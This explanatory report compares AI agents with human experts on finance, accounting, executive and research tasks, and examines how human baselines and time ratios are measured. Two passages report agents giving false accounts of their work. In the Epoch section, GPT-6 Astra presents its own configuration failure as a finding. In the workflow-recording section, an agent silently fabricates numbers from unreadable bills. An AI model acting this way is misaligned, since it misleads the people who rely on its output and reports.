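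Experts did 10 of the 25 tasks in FrontierFinance. At the same average of 18.3 hours per task, the other 15 would have taken them about 275 more hours, and the full set of results would have had a good chance of showing whether GPT-5.4 was really behind the experts.

Another option is to run the agent several times on each task and average its scores, to reduce the effect of luck. If GPT-5.4's score on a given task had a standard deviation of 6 points between runs, averaging eight runs would reduce the number of tasks needed from about 24 to about 18. The extra runs are cheap, at about $15 each for GPT-5.4. But seven extra runs on each of ten tasks would produce 70 more workbooks to grade. Grading took at least two and a half hours per workbook, so this would add at least 175 hours. Extra tasks are probably a better use of that time, because they also show how the agent does on a wider range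 of work.

The same problem affects comparisons between agents. *DeepFinance* (Hahn et al., 2026) tested 22 model configurations on 21 private equity and investment banking tasks that each take a professional 27.1 hours on average. GPT-6 Astra, at its maximum reasoning setting, met the most rubric criteria (57.6%), but the top four configurations were not statistically distinguishable.

### Is six points a lot?

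Krumdick and colleagues conclude that even a modest gap, such as 6%, marks "a critical threshold in professional utility". They reason that a shortfall of this size often comes from faults that make the whole workbook unreliable or impossible to check. The calculation above weakens this conclusion, since ten tasks don't establish that GPT-5.4 has a six-point shortfall.

The buyout rubric shows why the size of the gap can't settle the matter. Its criteria add up to roughly 940 points, so 6.3% is about 60 points. A workbook would lose 60 points if it had no working mechanism for using spare cash to repay debt (30 points) and if the interest expense were missing from the forecast (another 30). Nobody could trust the investment return it calculated. A submission would also lose 60 points if the workbook were perfect and the memo somewhat thin:

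- a solid but superficial description of the business (20 points lost)
- deal terms with little comparison to similar deals (20)
- an incomplete account of the industry (10)
- sensible risks with only vague requests for further data (10)

A senior colleague could fix that memo in an afternoon, and the numbers would not change.

The rebuild counts measure usefulness more directly, and they don't show a threshold between GPT-5.4 and the experts. Two of GPT-5.4's ten workbooks needed rebuilding, against one of the experts' ten. With so few tasks, the true rebuild rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 56% for GPT-5.4 and from under 1% to about 45% for the experts. Opus 4.6's six in ten implies a rate of at least 26%. The warning about a critical threshold therefore has much better support for Opus 4.6, whose average was 15 points below the experts', than for a gap of six points.

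However, the faults that the experts and agents lost points for are a better argument for that conclusion. The experts' workbooks were mechanically sound, and their main weakness was simplistic forecasting. Some assumed that a cost would stay at a fixed percentage of sales, or used a short historical average despite a visible trend. A reviewer who disagrees with such an assumption can change one cell, and the rest of the workbook updates. The agents often typed in values where formulas belonged, and a reviewer has to find and replace these before using the workbook to test anything. An expert and an agent could therefore both score 75% but leave a reviewer with very different amounts of work. Rubrics that deduct more points for faults that take longer to fix, as these do, should capture some of this difference, but probably not all of it.

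### What may have pushed the scores up or down

The experts had spent two or three years building financial models. That experience suits the tasks, because most of the briefs put the reader in the role of an associate, a fairly junior rank at an investment bank. But someone more senior normally reviews an associate's workbook before a client sees it. The experts scored 77.2% with first versions that each person made alone, and a team with a reviewer would presumably do better. The experts were also unpaid, so some may have worked less carefully than they would for a client.

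Krumdick and colleagues barred the experts from using plug-ins because the agents had none, but the conditions were still unequal because the agents could automate their work by writing Python code to generate an entire workbook. The restriction probably affected the experts' hours more than their scores, since plug-ins mostly speed up work that an analyst can also do by hand.

Both the experts and the agents also had the rubric while they worked. A real client doesn't provide a marking scheme with the point value of each formatting rule. Knowing the criteria should help anyone, but it could help agents more if they are better at following long written lists than at guessing what a bank expects. In that case, the scores may understate how far an agent would fall behind on an ordinary request. No one has tested this by running the tasks without the rubric.

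Different graders scored the experts' work and the agents', which could affect the comparison too. The annotators who graded the agents' workbooks had finance degrees and two to three years of work with financial data, but their expertise was in making templates, not building models from scratch. When they disagreed with the lead expert, it was mostly about whether a workbook's construction made it easy to verify and maintain, which is where the agents were weakest, and rarely about whether a number was correct. If the annotators were a few points more lenient on this than the expert, the real gap is larger than 6.3 points, and if they were stricter, it could disappear. A difference in strictness is much less likely to explain a 15-point gap.

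Another limitation is that each agent apparently did each task only once. The standard deviations in the table therefore mix variation between tasks with variation between runs, and the experts' also include differences between people. GPT-5.4's ten scores have a standard deviation of only about 9 points, so its run-to-run variation is probably well below the 14 points found in APEX-Agents. This makes sense because FrontierFinance has as many as 141 criteria for one kind of financial model, compared with about four per task in APEX-Agents, and a single slip usually lowers the score only slightly. Opus 4.6's standard deviation of about 15 points leaves much more room for chance. The six tasks it failed may not be the six it is worst at.

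The agents worked in a minimal harness, and a better one might have raised their scores. A separate benchmark from August 2026, also called *FrontierFinance*, tests agents on investment research questions. In its tests, the tools around a model affected performance as much as the model itself. Agents write long answers for that benchmark instead of building spreadsheets, so its scores can't be compared with those of Krumdick and colleagues.

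Finally, two tasks of each kind are too few to show whether agents are better at some kinds of financial model than others. The AI judge scored all five tasks of each kind, but its scores are generous and don't match results elsewhere. It gave GPT-5.4 its highest average on discounted cash flow models (97.4%) and its lowest on three-statement models (76.9%). In the *Excel Modeling Benchmark* (2026), a similar test run by Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI models, nearly all agents did worst on buyout and discounted cash flow models. The tasks and grading differ, so both results could be right, but neither is reliable enough to decide which financial models to give an agent.

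### Newer models

Newer models have replaced both agents in this comparison. By October 2026, Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.7, 4.8, 5 and 5.5, and OpenAI had released GPT-6. The public release of FrontierFinance still includes only the April results as a baseline. It has no automatic scorer, so anyone who wants to test a newer model has to recruit graders or write an automatic judge.

The Excel Modeling Benchmark gives some idea of how much agents have improved since then. Its tasks also require complete workbooks, and each should take an expert at least five hours, but the benchmark has no human scores. The October 20 results omit GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 but include Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, two other models that Krumdick and colleagues tested with their AI judge.

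| Agent | Overall | Filling in a given template | Building from nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (preview) | 52.6% | 47.2% | 57.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60.2% | 55.2% | 64.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 64.5% | 61.8% | 66.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 73.6% | 74.7% | 72.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 76.7% | 80.8% | 72.6% |

Claude Fable 5.1 leads Sonnet 4.6 by over 16 points overall. Most of that lead comes from the half of the test in which the agent fills in a prepared workbook and every cell has to match the reference answer. In the other half, which is more like FrontierFinance, the agent builds the workbook from scratch and a rubric gives partial credit. On those tasks, Fable 5.1 leads Sonnet 4.6 by only about 8 points and GPT-5.5, the successor to GPT-5.4, by about 6.

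If the best agents had gained a similar 6 to 8 points on FrontierFinance since GPT-5.4, they would now be about level with its experts. This is a rough guess, because the gap between two models can differ from one benchmark to another. For example, Sonnet 4.6 led Gemini 3.1 Pro by 20 points on FrontierFinance, where Sonnet 4.6 was itself the judge, but by less than 8 points according to Vals AI.

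Agents also have room to improve on other finance work. Vals AI's *Finance Agent Leaderboard and Methodology* covers the research tasks of a financial analyst. Claude Fable 5.2 ranked first on November 19, 2026, with a score of 69.5%.

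## In which professions do agents now lead, and where do they trail?

GPT-5.4 scored about six points below the experts on the financial models in FrontierFinance, a gap that could be due to chance. Three studies from the second half of 2026 found much wider gaps. Claude Opus 5 did far better than licensed accountants on month-end bookkeeping, but the best models did far worse than human experts on European business decisions and fell short of the standard that Epoch AI sets for its own employees.

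Part of the reason agents appear to have overtaken accountants but not executives or researchers is that the three studies compared them with very different groups of people.

### Month-end accounting

Accountants close a company's books each month by checking and correcting its records and finalizing the figures for its reports. For the October 2026 study that Barton describes, Mercor used four of these closes as tasks. The accountants had to find the right numbers in a company's working files, do the calculations and submit a table of results. Mercor had planned to measure how much AI helps accountants, but models alone already scored 100%, which left no room for improvement. Mercor therefore published a comparison of AI with accountants working without it.

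The accountants scored about 37% on average, with results ranging from 0% to about 90%. Most of their attempts took between half an hour and three hours. Opus 5 got all 20 of its attempts completely right, beating even the best accountant, and spent less than ten minutes on each.

Opus 5 cost $0.21 for each rubric criterion it met. At the median US wage for the profession, the accountants cost $10.35, or 49 times as much. Part of that ratio comes from their mistakes, because the hours count even when the work misses the criterion. If the accountants had met every criterion in the same time, they would have cost about $3.80 per criterion, which is still 18 times as much as Opus 5. (This assumes that 37% is the share of criteria they met.)

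Opus 5's twenty perfect attempts at four tasks are good evidence that it can do those tasks, but weak evidence about the rest of accounting. Mercor had simplified the tasks from its APEX-Accounting benchmark, and agents do much worse on the full versions. Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Accounting* describes 100 tasks with 1,475 criteria, in which agents work from incomplete records and carry figures through several applications. In late 2026, Gemini 4 Argon led the leaderboard in Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* with 71.5%, just ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 with 70.4%. Agents have more trouble with reasoning than with finding information. In a July analysis of earlier agents, Mercor (2026) attributed 19 of Claude Fable 5's 24 failures and 21 of GPT-5.6 Sol's 28 to reasoning.

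Barton's title says that AI now outperforms junior accountants, but the participants averaged more than five years of experience, which many firms would call mid-level. The distinction matters because 37% is slightly better than the task writers guessed for a junior accountant but much worse than they guessed for a mid-level one.

### Executive decisions in Europe

For EuroExec, published in August 2026, Arnal and colleagues recruited 47 experts in finance, marketing, business and product management through CV screening and interviews. The experts wrote 413 questions based on cases from their own careers. In one question, the chief executive of a German grocery chain with 2,000 stores wants higher margins and 20% more revenue within five years, without taking on too much debt. The answer should be a one-page memo that recommends one of three strategies, two of which involve a major expansion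 into Italy.

Each EuroExec question has a checklist of five to ten things a good answer should contain. An answer *solves* the question if it averages at least 3 out of 5 on a general rubric and meets at least 60% of the checklist. The models received only the text of the question, without tools or files, so EuroExec tests models rather than agents in the sense used here.

Claude Fable 5 solved 56.9% of the questions, GPT-5.5 solved 51.3%, Claude Opus 4.8 solved 34.1%, and Mistral Large came last with 18.4%. Human experts scored 92.4%, but on only 33 questions, which were harder than average for the models. Fable 5 solved 39.4% of those 33, so it trailed the experts by 53 points on the same questions, compared with 35.5 points if its overall score is used. The small sample makes the margin of error wide, but a cautious 95% interval for the gap runs from about 34 to 72 points, which is too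 far from zero for luck to explain the gap.

A better explanation for part of it is that the people who wrote the 33 human answers had also written the questions and the checklists. Other experts graded the answers without knowing which were human, so they could not easily have favoured their colleagues. But the answer writers knew what the graders would look for, an advantage the models lacked. Arnal and colleagues also screened out questions that gave checklist items away. In the grocery case, the checklist includes a yearly breakdown of capital spending and a comparison of labour costs with and without the move into Italy, neither of which is requested in the question. Two graders gave one model's memo 2 and 1.5 out of 8 on the checklist.

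A good executive might include both without being told, and EuroExec is meant to test that judgment. Still, the experts' scores look like those of people with inside knowledge. They led Fable 5 by only 0.29 points out of 5 (4.33 against 4.04) on the general rubric, which is the same for every question, but by 40 percentage points (94.9% against 54.8%) on the checklists.

The experts' advantage probably doesn't come entirely from inside knowledge. Graders also ranked the seven answers to each question by preference, and they put the human answer first 74% of the time and Fable 5's first 9% of the time. The graders had the checklist in front of them, so the ranking is not fully independent of it. Measuring how much of the lead is real would require giving the questions to executives who had never seen the checklists.

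The choice of questions also lowered the models' scores. Question writers had to keep revising each question or its checklist until Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and cheap model, met no more than 60% of the checklist on average over five tries, as judged by another model. This took about 30 attempts per question. Because this process removed business questions that a small model answers well, Fable 5's 56.9% does not estimate how often it would satisfy an executive asking for advice.

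### Epoch AI's own work

Epoch AI tested models on work that its staff do. The project grew out of Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job*, in which one researcher tried to hand his regular tasks to AI agents. The agents failed all of them, although he expected that to change by the end of the decade.

The October 2026 version had 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and the design of research projects. Six models each received roughly the background a new employee would get, a workspace and a Google account (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Each model had one attempt per task and no human help. The rubrics listed what Epoch would expect from an employee, and a score of 100% meant Epoch could safely automate the task.

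*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with averages of 65%. The agents did better on coding and data analysis than on open-ended work. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's style to follow when it designed a graphic, but it included so much information that the chart was hard to read. An Epoch designer given the same task made a clean, simple chart.

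Hong and colleagues point out that the criteria agents meet may be the easy ones, so 65% does not mean agents are 65% of the way to automation. Epoch would have rejected every one of these deliverables or sent it back for revision if an employee had submitted it.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) tested six models, including the two newest. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, the same as GPT-6 Astra a month earlier, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher. No model met the employee standard on any task, although two Claude models reached contractor level when analysing a data centre. Despite the 17-point difference, the two newest models are roughly tied at the top of Epoch's own index of general AI capability, so an organisation that picked a model by its place on that index could have ended up with much worse work.

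These scores compare the agents with a standard rather than with a group of people. Epoch's employees presumably don't all reach 100% on a first draft without feedback, so the agents may trail an employee's first attempt by less than 35 points, or less than 18 for Fable 5.2. The October results also cover only 11 tasks, with one attempt at each.

Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task from the October test because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Dropping such tasks is a sensible way to keep the test informative, but it makes the result that "no model met the standard on any task" less surprising. If Epoch removes tasks once agents learn to do them, the remaining tasks will always be ones that agents fail, however much of Epoch's work agents have taken over.

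### What decides who leads?

| Field | Date | Best model | Human comparison | Human score | Model's score | Who leads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Month-end accounting, simplified | October 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 12 licensed accountants new to the tasks | about 37% | 100% | agent, by about 63 points |
| European executive decisions | August 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | authors of the 33 questions | 92.4% | 39.4% | experts, by 53 points |
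| Work at Epoch AI | October 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra | standard for employees | 100% by definition | 65% | human standard, by 35 points |
| Work at Epoch AI | November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | standard for employees | 100% by definition | 82% | human standard, by 18 points |

The humans' preparation strongly affects the comparison. The accountants were given an unfamiliar company's files and had no colleagues to ask, while the EuroExec experts answered questions they had written about cases they had lived through. More than 40 professionals with a median of 11 years of experience wrote the full APEX-Accounting tasks, and their solutions became the basis of the rubrics. If Mercor had used those solutions as its human baseline, as EuroExec did with its question writers' answers, the accountants would have scored close to 100% and led the best agent by nearly 30 points instead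 of trailing it.

Barton explains that tasks made harder so that models fail can also be too hard for unaided humans. Some now take many experts tens of hours to build, and one person could not complete them without similar time and help. EuroExec also made its questions harder for a model, but this did not lower the human score, because the people who answered the questions were the ones who had made them harder.

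The Mercor study may show an odd effect of this process. The best agents still lost more than a quarter of the marks on the full tasks, but on the simplified ones Opus 5 lost none, while the accountants lost most of theirs. Simplifying the tasks seems to have removed the parts that were hard for agents and kept those that are hard for people, such as noticing one requirement buried among many files. Barton concludes that benchmark designers should look for work that used to be impossible or too expensive, instead of copying what people already do. That could be a good way to find new uses for agents, but it would be a poor test of whether an agent can do an accountant's present job.

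Agents' performance also depends on how fully the brief describes the work. The best evidence comes from Epoch, because the same agents faced the same kind of standard throughout and still did better when the task was well defined. The accounting tasks fit this pattern too, since each had a definite set of correct numbers. In EuroExec, by contrast, the models had to work out what the client would want.

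It is harder to tell how much of the models' trouble with open-ended work comes from missing information and how much from poor judgment. Giving the EuroExec models the checklists would be one way to find out. If their solve rate rose to 90%, they could already do the work and only needed to know what was required. The FrontierFinance result is weak evidence that this could happen, because both sides had the rubric and the gap between them was small. But missing information does not seem to explain GPT-6 Astra's mistake in the pilot experiment, since the model had the failed runs and misread them.

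Agents can also trail when the goal is clear. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked agents to invent a training method for AI models that would match the gains from a recently published human one. Success meant a measurable improvement in performance, and the agents could run experiments with thousands of dollars' worth of computing. Their best method achieved 15% of the human method's gains. This is a demanding comparison, because it sets the agents against a published success and leaves out the human teams whose ideas failed. It also involves only one human method. The result shows that the agents could not match a good discovery on demand, but it doesn't show that a typical researcher could.

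A newer model can reverse a result within months. On the four accounting tasks, GPT-4o scored close to zero, o3 passed the accountants' average in spring 2025, and GPT-5 reached about 69%. But newer models aren't necessarily better, and the open-weight model Qwen3.5-122B still scores below the accountants. EuroExec's results predate Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, so the models' deficit may well have shrunk since August. Arnal and colleagues warn that testing new models gets harder over time, as they lose access to the experts who graded the original answers.

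The studies suggest that whether agents lead depends more on the type of task than on the profession. Agents lead on self-contained work where definite answers have to be found in a lot of material, at least against people who are new to the files. They trail on work that requires deciding what would be useful or noticing that a result makes no sense. Most professions include both kinds of work. Accountants also talk to clients and decide which questions to ask, and Barton notes that the study tested neither.

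### What makes a human baseline sound?

In *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency*, Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) reviewed 115 human baselines and concluded that the usual methods lack the rigor and documentation needed for firm comparisons between people and models. They propose a checklist for designing, running and reporting such baselines. Several conditions on the checklist could change the results above.

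The comparison has two sample sizes, the number of people and the number of tasks. Suppose the accountants' individual averages had a standard deviation of 25 points, which is plausible given how widely their results varied. The average of 12 people would then have a margin of error of about 16 points, so similar accountants might average anywhere from 21% to 53% on the same tasks. That range is wide, but all of it is far below 100%, so 12 people were enough to show who did better. Four tasks are far too few to represent accounting, and testing 100 more accountants on the same four would not change that.

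*Recruitment* determines which people the "human" result represents. A sound study defines its population, such as licensed accountants in their first five years, and recruits from it. The people who write the tasks should not also do them. The FrontierFinance experts had never seen their tasks before, but the EuroExec answers and Epoch's standard for employees don't meet that condition.

Pay affects who takes part and how hard they try. EuroExec paid its contributors a monthly stipend based on pay for early-career professionals in their own countries. That seems low for people who are supposed to represent executive judgment, and senior executives may have had little reason to sign up. The FrontierFinance experts were unpaid, while METR paid bonuses for success and speed in its study of software tasks. These differences don't make any result wrong, but a score of 77% from an unpaid volunteer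 isn't equivalent to the same score from a well-paid professional.

Experts and models should have either the same tools or tools like those each would use at work. Mercor's accountants could not use AI, which gives the cleanest comparison of a person with a model, but fewer and fewer real accountants work that way. EuroExec's models had no web access, and Arnal and colleagues do not report whether the experts looked anything up while writing their answers. If they did, some of the 53-point gap comes from access to information.

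*Time limits* matter because people usually improve a draft when they have longer to work on it. Arnal and colleagues don't say how long the experts spent. A memo written in an afternoon and one polished over a week would be different baselines, and only the first would help much in judging the advice an executive could get on the same day. A limit can also be unfair to people when a whole team built the task, as in accounting. The best solution is to report scores at more than one time limit, which would show whether the accountants were still improving when they stopped.

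### Who has a stake in the results?

Mercor sells the work of vetted professionals to AI developers. Sacra's *Mercor*, a profile by an investment research firm, estimates that the company's annualised gross revenue rose from $760 million at the end of 2025 to $3 billion at the end of October 2026, as AI labs and technology companies bought expertise for training and developing models. A study in which a leading model beats accountants makes the products of Mercor's customers look good. Barton advises moving benchmarks on to harder tasks, which would also create more demand for experts to write them. Mercor made APEX-Accounting in partnership with Ramp, which sells software for managing company spending and bookkeeping. Ramp could also gain if more firms trusted agents with their accounts.

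However, Barton writes that the results do not mean accountants are replaceable, and that the tasks happened to test what AI does best. Barton also writes that Mercor considered not publishing the findings because people might misread them.

EuroExec concludes that no automatic method can match human graders. That conclusion favours anyone with a panel of experts, and all five authors work at Sovrano AI, which assembled the paper's panel of 47. However, an appendix gives the results for the 33 shared questions, so outsiders can calculate the like-for-like gap.

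Epoch's staff have a more personal stake, because they set the standard for their own jobs and then judged whether AI met it. They could be too strict with AI or too impressed by it. Blind grading of AI work mixed with some of the staff's own first drafts would test for both biases and give Epoch the measured human score it currently lacks.

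## How much faster are agents, and what do the time figures count?

In published comparisons, agents range from 72 times as fast as humans, on audit workpapers, to nearly 4 times as slow, on small jobs such as picking a date on a web page. Much of that range depends on the type of work, because agents are fast when they can write text or code and slow when they have to look at a screen and click. The rest comes from how time is measured, since the human and agent figures seldom count the same things.

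### Whose hours are the human hours?

Experts took an average of 18.3 hours on the FrontierFinance tasks, compared with an estimated 12.5. The largest underestimate was for three-statement models, which were expected to take 13 to 16 hours. The experts spent 35 hours on each of the two they built, and those two models account for about two-thirds of the overrun. Lender models took less time than expected, averaging 7 hours against an estimate of 10 to 12, partly because the experts had recent practice on buyout models.

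Krumdick and colleagues discussed the difference with the analysts afterwards. The estimates came from a finance professional who helped design the tasks and was picturing someone working efficiently through a familiar routine. The analysts had to follow someone else's rubric, which added work and pulled them away from their usual methods. Slides and very detailed forecasts also took extra time.

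The 19-to-1 time gap for GPT-5.4 therefore includes some hours that an analyst wouldn't spend on an ordinary assignment. The experts' hours are probably also approximate. All ten figures are whole or half hours, and both three-statement models took exactly 35 hours, which suggests that the experts logged their time by hand or recalled it later.

How well people already know the work matters even more. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, METR compared how long different people took to fix a small set of issues in its own software. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. If an agent fixes an issue in ten minutes and a maintainer needs half an hour, the agent is 3 times as fast as the maintainer but 15 to 54 times as fast as a contractor. For a company, the relevant comparison is with whoever would otherwise do the job, which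 for routine fixes is usually a maintainer.

The FrontierFinance experts were more like the contractors, since they had never seen the tasks before. An analyst who had followed Electronic Arts for years would presumably have needed fewer hours. Familiarity can affect estimated times too. For SWE-bench Verified, a set of software issues, the annotators estimated times for an engineer who had already spent a few hours getting to know the code, and presumably didn't count those hours.

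When several people do the same task, someone has to reduce their times to one number. METR used the geometric mean, which for two people is the square root of their times multiplied together. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is 2 hours and the ordinary average is 2.5. The geometric mean is never the larger of the two, so METR's human times are somewhat shorter than ordinary averages would be. (For 21 tasks METR had no human times and used its researchers' estimates.)

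### What the agent's clock leaves out

The time reported for an agent often excludes some of the time that elapsed. Krumdick and colleagues ran their agents in Inspect, a testing framework from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), and reported "working time". Inspect's documentation page *Setting Limits* defines this as clock time minus waiting. Waiting includes queuing for a connection to the model, retrying requests that failed because of heavy traffic, and pausing for a person to approve an action or answer a question. Time spent running a tool normally counts as working time, so a slow spreadsheet calculation is included.

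Working time is the better measure for comparing two models because it doesn't depend on how busy the servers were. Someone waiting for a workbook cares about clock time, which can be much longer, according to the documentation. GPT-5.4's 0.97 hours is probably working time, since it nearly equals the working time Krumdick and colleagues report for all 25 tasks.

The experts' hours also exclude waiting time. An expert who starts an 18.3-hour model at 9 a.m. on Monday and works eight hours a day without breaks finishes at about 11:20 a.m. on Wednesday, roughly 50 hours later. If the agent had no delays, the ratio of clock times would be about 50 to 1 instead of 19 to 1.

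Speed also depends on what the customer pays. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes a fast mode that runs the model up to twice as quickly for twice the price, so a time measured in one mode is a poor estimate of the time in the other.

*Parallel runs* can widen the gap further. GPT-5.4's longest run on the ten FrontierFinance tasks took 1.52 hours, so ten copies started together could have finished all ten workbooks in about that time. One expert would have needed 183 hours, about 120 times as long. Ten experts working in parallel would have needed 35 hours, about 23 times as long. Starting ten copies of an agent is much easier than finding ten free analysts, so the larger ratio may suit some firms, but most of the difference between the two ratios comes from the number of workers.

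People may also do part of the job before the agent's timing starts. For a study of agents on real software projects, METR (2025) built and tested an environment for each task so that the agents didn't have to install anything. This made the comparison fairer, because maintainers already have such an environment on their own computers. A company trying an agent on a new project would have to do this setup itself, although it could spread the time over many tasks.

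### Counting the failures

Agents' failed runs often take longer than their successful ones. *An Illusion of Progress?* (2025), a study of agents that use websites, found that three of them took nearly twice as many steps on tasks they failed as on tasks they completed, mainly because they repeated actions or met unexpected pop-ups. *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026) found that failed runs with a small model were also much longer and more repetitive than successful ones.

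A time figure based only on successes therefore makes an agent look faster than it is. If a successful run takes *s* minutes, a failed one takes *f* minutes, and each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, then

average time per success = *s* + *f* × (1 − *p*) / *p*

The fraction is the average number of failures before a success. If successful attempts take 20 minutes, failed attempts take 40 and half of all attempts succeed, getting one success takes 60 minutes on average.

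This greatly changes the result for FinancialAuditBench, where only 7.58% of the agents' revenue workpapers passed the strict check. If every run took the median of 10 minutes, each correct workpaper would need about 132 minutes of agent time. Human experts would then take 3.6 to 5.5 times as long as the agents, instead of 48 to 72 times as long.

Even that is optimistic, because the formula assumes that each attempt has the same chance of success and that someone notices a failure at once. In practice, an agent may fail a particular task every time, and someone has to spend time reviewing the workpapers to find out which are wrong. METR's human times have a similar bias, because they come only from people who succeeded.

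### The average depends on the method

Here is an invented example with two tasks, one of which suits the agent much better than the other.

| Task | Expert | Agent | Expert's time ÷ agent's | Agent's time ÷ expert's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build a financial model | 20 hours | 0.5 hours | 40 | 0.025 |
| File an expense claim on an old website | 0.5 hours | 1 hour | 0.5 | 2 |
| Average | 10.25 hours | 0.75 hours | 20.25 | 1.01 |

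The same four times give different speedups depending on how they are averaged. The *ratio of averages* divides 10.25 by 0.75, which makes the agent almost 14 times as fast. The *average of ratios* takes the mean of 40 and 0.5, which makes it about 20 times as fast. But averaging the inverted ratios, 1/40 and 2, makes the agent appear slightly slower than the expert.

The ratio of averages is the right choice for someone who has to get both tasks done, because it compares total hours, but this means long tasks dominate it. An average of ratios gives each task equal weight, but one extreme ratio can dominate the result, and which one does depends on which time is the numerator. The geometric mean avoids that problem because it gives 4.5 to 1 either way.

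The choice of averaging method matters less when the ratios are more similar across tasks. For GPT-5.4 on the ten FrontierFinance tasks, the ratio of averages is 19 to 1, the average of ratios is 20 to 1, and the geometric mean is 17 to 1. Averaging the inverted ratios gives 14 to 1.

*An Illusion of Progress?* compares steps rather than hours. It divides the agent's steps on each task by a human reference number, then averages these ratios over the tasks the agent completed. OpenAI's Operator averaged 2.6 times the human number, while other agents averaged about 1.0. Operator explored websites more thoroughly, sometimes for as long as 44 minutes, while the others tended to commit to one approach and get stuck. Since each agent's average covers only its own successes, an agent that completes only the simplest tasks can still look efficient.

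### Recordings of people and agents doing the same work

The most detailed comparison of how people and agents spend their time is *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, October 2025), which recorded both doing the same 16 tasks. The method is still useful, but the results are out of date because the agents ran on models such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, which newer ones have long since replaced.

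The researchers selected 287 occupations that involve computer work from a US Department of Labor database. They identified five kinds of skill (data analysis, engineering, computation, writing and design) that together cover 71.9% of the daily tasks in those occupations. The 16 test tasks included checking attendance records, matching invoices, writing a job description and designing a company's landing page.

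Three freelancers did each task, which made 48 human recordings. They could use any software, and about a quarter used AI tools. A recording program saved every click and keystroke, along with screenshots. Four agent set-ups (ChatGPT Agent, Manus, and the open-source OpenHands with two models) did the same tasks, which made another 64 recordings.

Raw clicks and keystrokes are hard to compare, so Wang and colleagues turned each recording into a *workflow*, a sequence of steps with a goal for each. Software split the recording wherever the screen changed sharply. A language model then merged related neighbouring pieces and described their purpose. When the researchers matched the workflows, they found that people and agents followed broadly similar steps in nearly the same order, but with different tools. People worked in programs such as Excel, PowerPoint and Figma, while agents wrote code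 for almost everything, including slides and logos.

The agents took 88.6% less time than the people and 96.6% fewer actions. Some agents might have been quick only because they gave up early, so Wang and colleagues repeated the comparison on tasks that both groups completed successfully. The figures barely changed, at 88.3% and 96.4%.

An agent that takes 88.3% less time is about 8.5 times as fast, and the 19 to 1 ratio in FrontierFinance is equivalent to 94.7% less time. The paper's introduction says that agents deliver work "88.3–96.6% faster", but 96.6% is the reduction in actions. That reduction means little for speed, because an agent can write a whole file in one action while a person's typing is split into many short actions.

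Two of the four agents, ChatGPT Agent and Manus, showed times only to the minute, so each recorded time could be off by up to 60 seconds. That could matter for a three-minute run but hardly matters for a half-hour one.

The agents' work was much worse, with an average success rate of 47.3% against 84.6% for the people, based on automatic checks at several points in each task. The difference was largest in engineering (25.0% against 91.7%). One agent that couldn't read scanned bills made up plausible numbers and put them in a spreadsheet without mentioning it. Dividing each side's time by its success rate reduces the agents' speed advantage from nearly 9 to 1 to about 5 to 1.

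The cost gap also shrinks after adjusting for success rates. The freelancers charged an average of $24.79 per task, while OpenHands cost $0.94 with GPT-4o and $2.39 with Claude Sonnet 4, making the freelancers 26 and 10 times as expensive. Dividing each cost by the success rate lowers those ratios to about 11 and 6. The adjusted ratios still overstate the agents' advantage, because half-correct work is often worth much less than half the price and the costs don't include anyone's time to check it.

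Wang and colleagues also found that Manus failed a data analysis task because it couldn't navigate the folders. After a person collected the files, Manus did the analysis correctly, and the job took 68.7% less time than it took a person working alone.

### Work through a graphical interface

Agents lose much of their speed advantage when they have to work through a graphical interface. An agent takes a screenshot, sends it to the model, waits for a decision, clicks, and starts again. *OSWorld-Human* (2025) found that model calls caused most of the delay, and that leading agents took 2.7 to 4.3 times as many steps as necessary.

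*OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark from XLANG Lab and collaborators, has 108 long tasks. In one, the agent must file an expense claim through an old company website. It has to find the receipts in an email account, check them against bank charges, and notice a new message that changes what it should claim.

OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra took roughly 40 minutes per task on the August 2026 version of the benchmark, and GPT-5.6 Sol took roughly 75. Astra also scored higher (72.6% against 65.7%). The times come from "latency simulations", so they were presumably calculated from assumed response speeds rather than measured in timed runs.

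For the original version, two people timed each task, and the median human time was about 1.6 hours, or 96 minutes. That is about 2.4 times OpenAI's figure for Astra and 1.3 times its figure for GPT-5.6 Sol, far below the 19 to 1 ratio in FrontierFinance.

This is only a rough comparison. OpenAI used only the tasks that work without internet access, while the human median covers all 108. If OpenAI's times are ordinary averages, they shouldn't be compared with a median, because a few very long tasks raise an average much more. Astra's 72.6% is also a partial score, which includes credit for checkpoints passed in unfinished tasks, and OpenAI doesn't report how many tasks it completed. A partial score can be much higher than the share of tasks completed. In the June 2026 results, Claude Opus 4.8 had a partial score of 54.8% but fully completed only 20.6% of the tasks.

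Some of the slowness comes from the harness. In the June tests, it paused for three seconds after every action to let the screen update. Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 318 actions per task when it took them one at a time, so the pauses alone added about 16 minutes per task. Letting Opus 4.8 choose several actions at once cut the rounds of back-and-forth from 190 to 103 per task.

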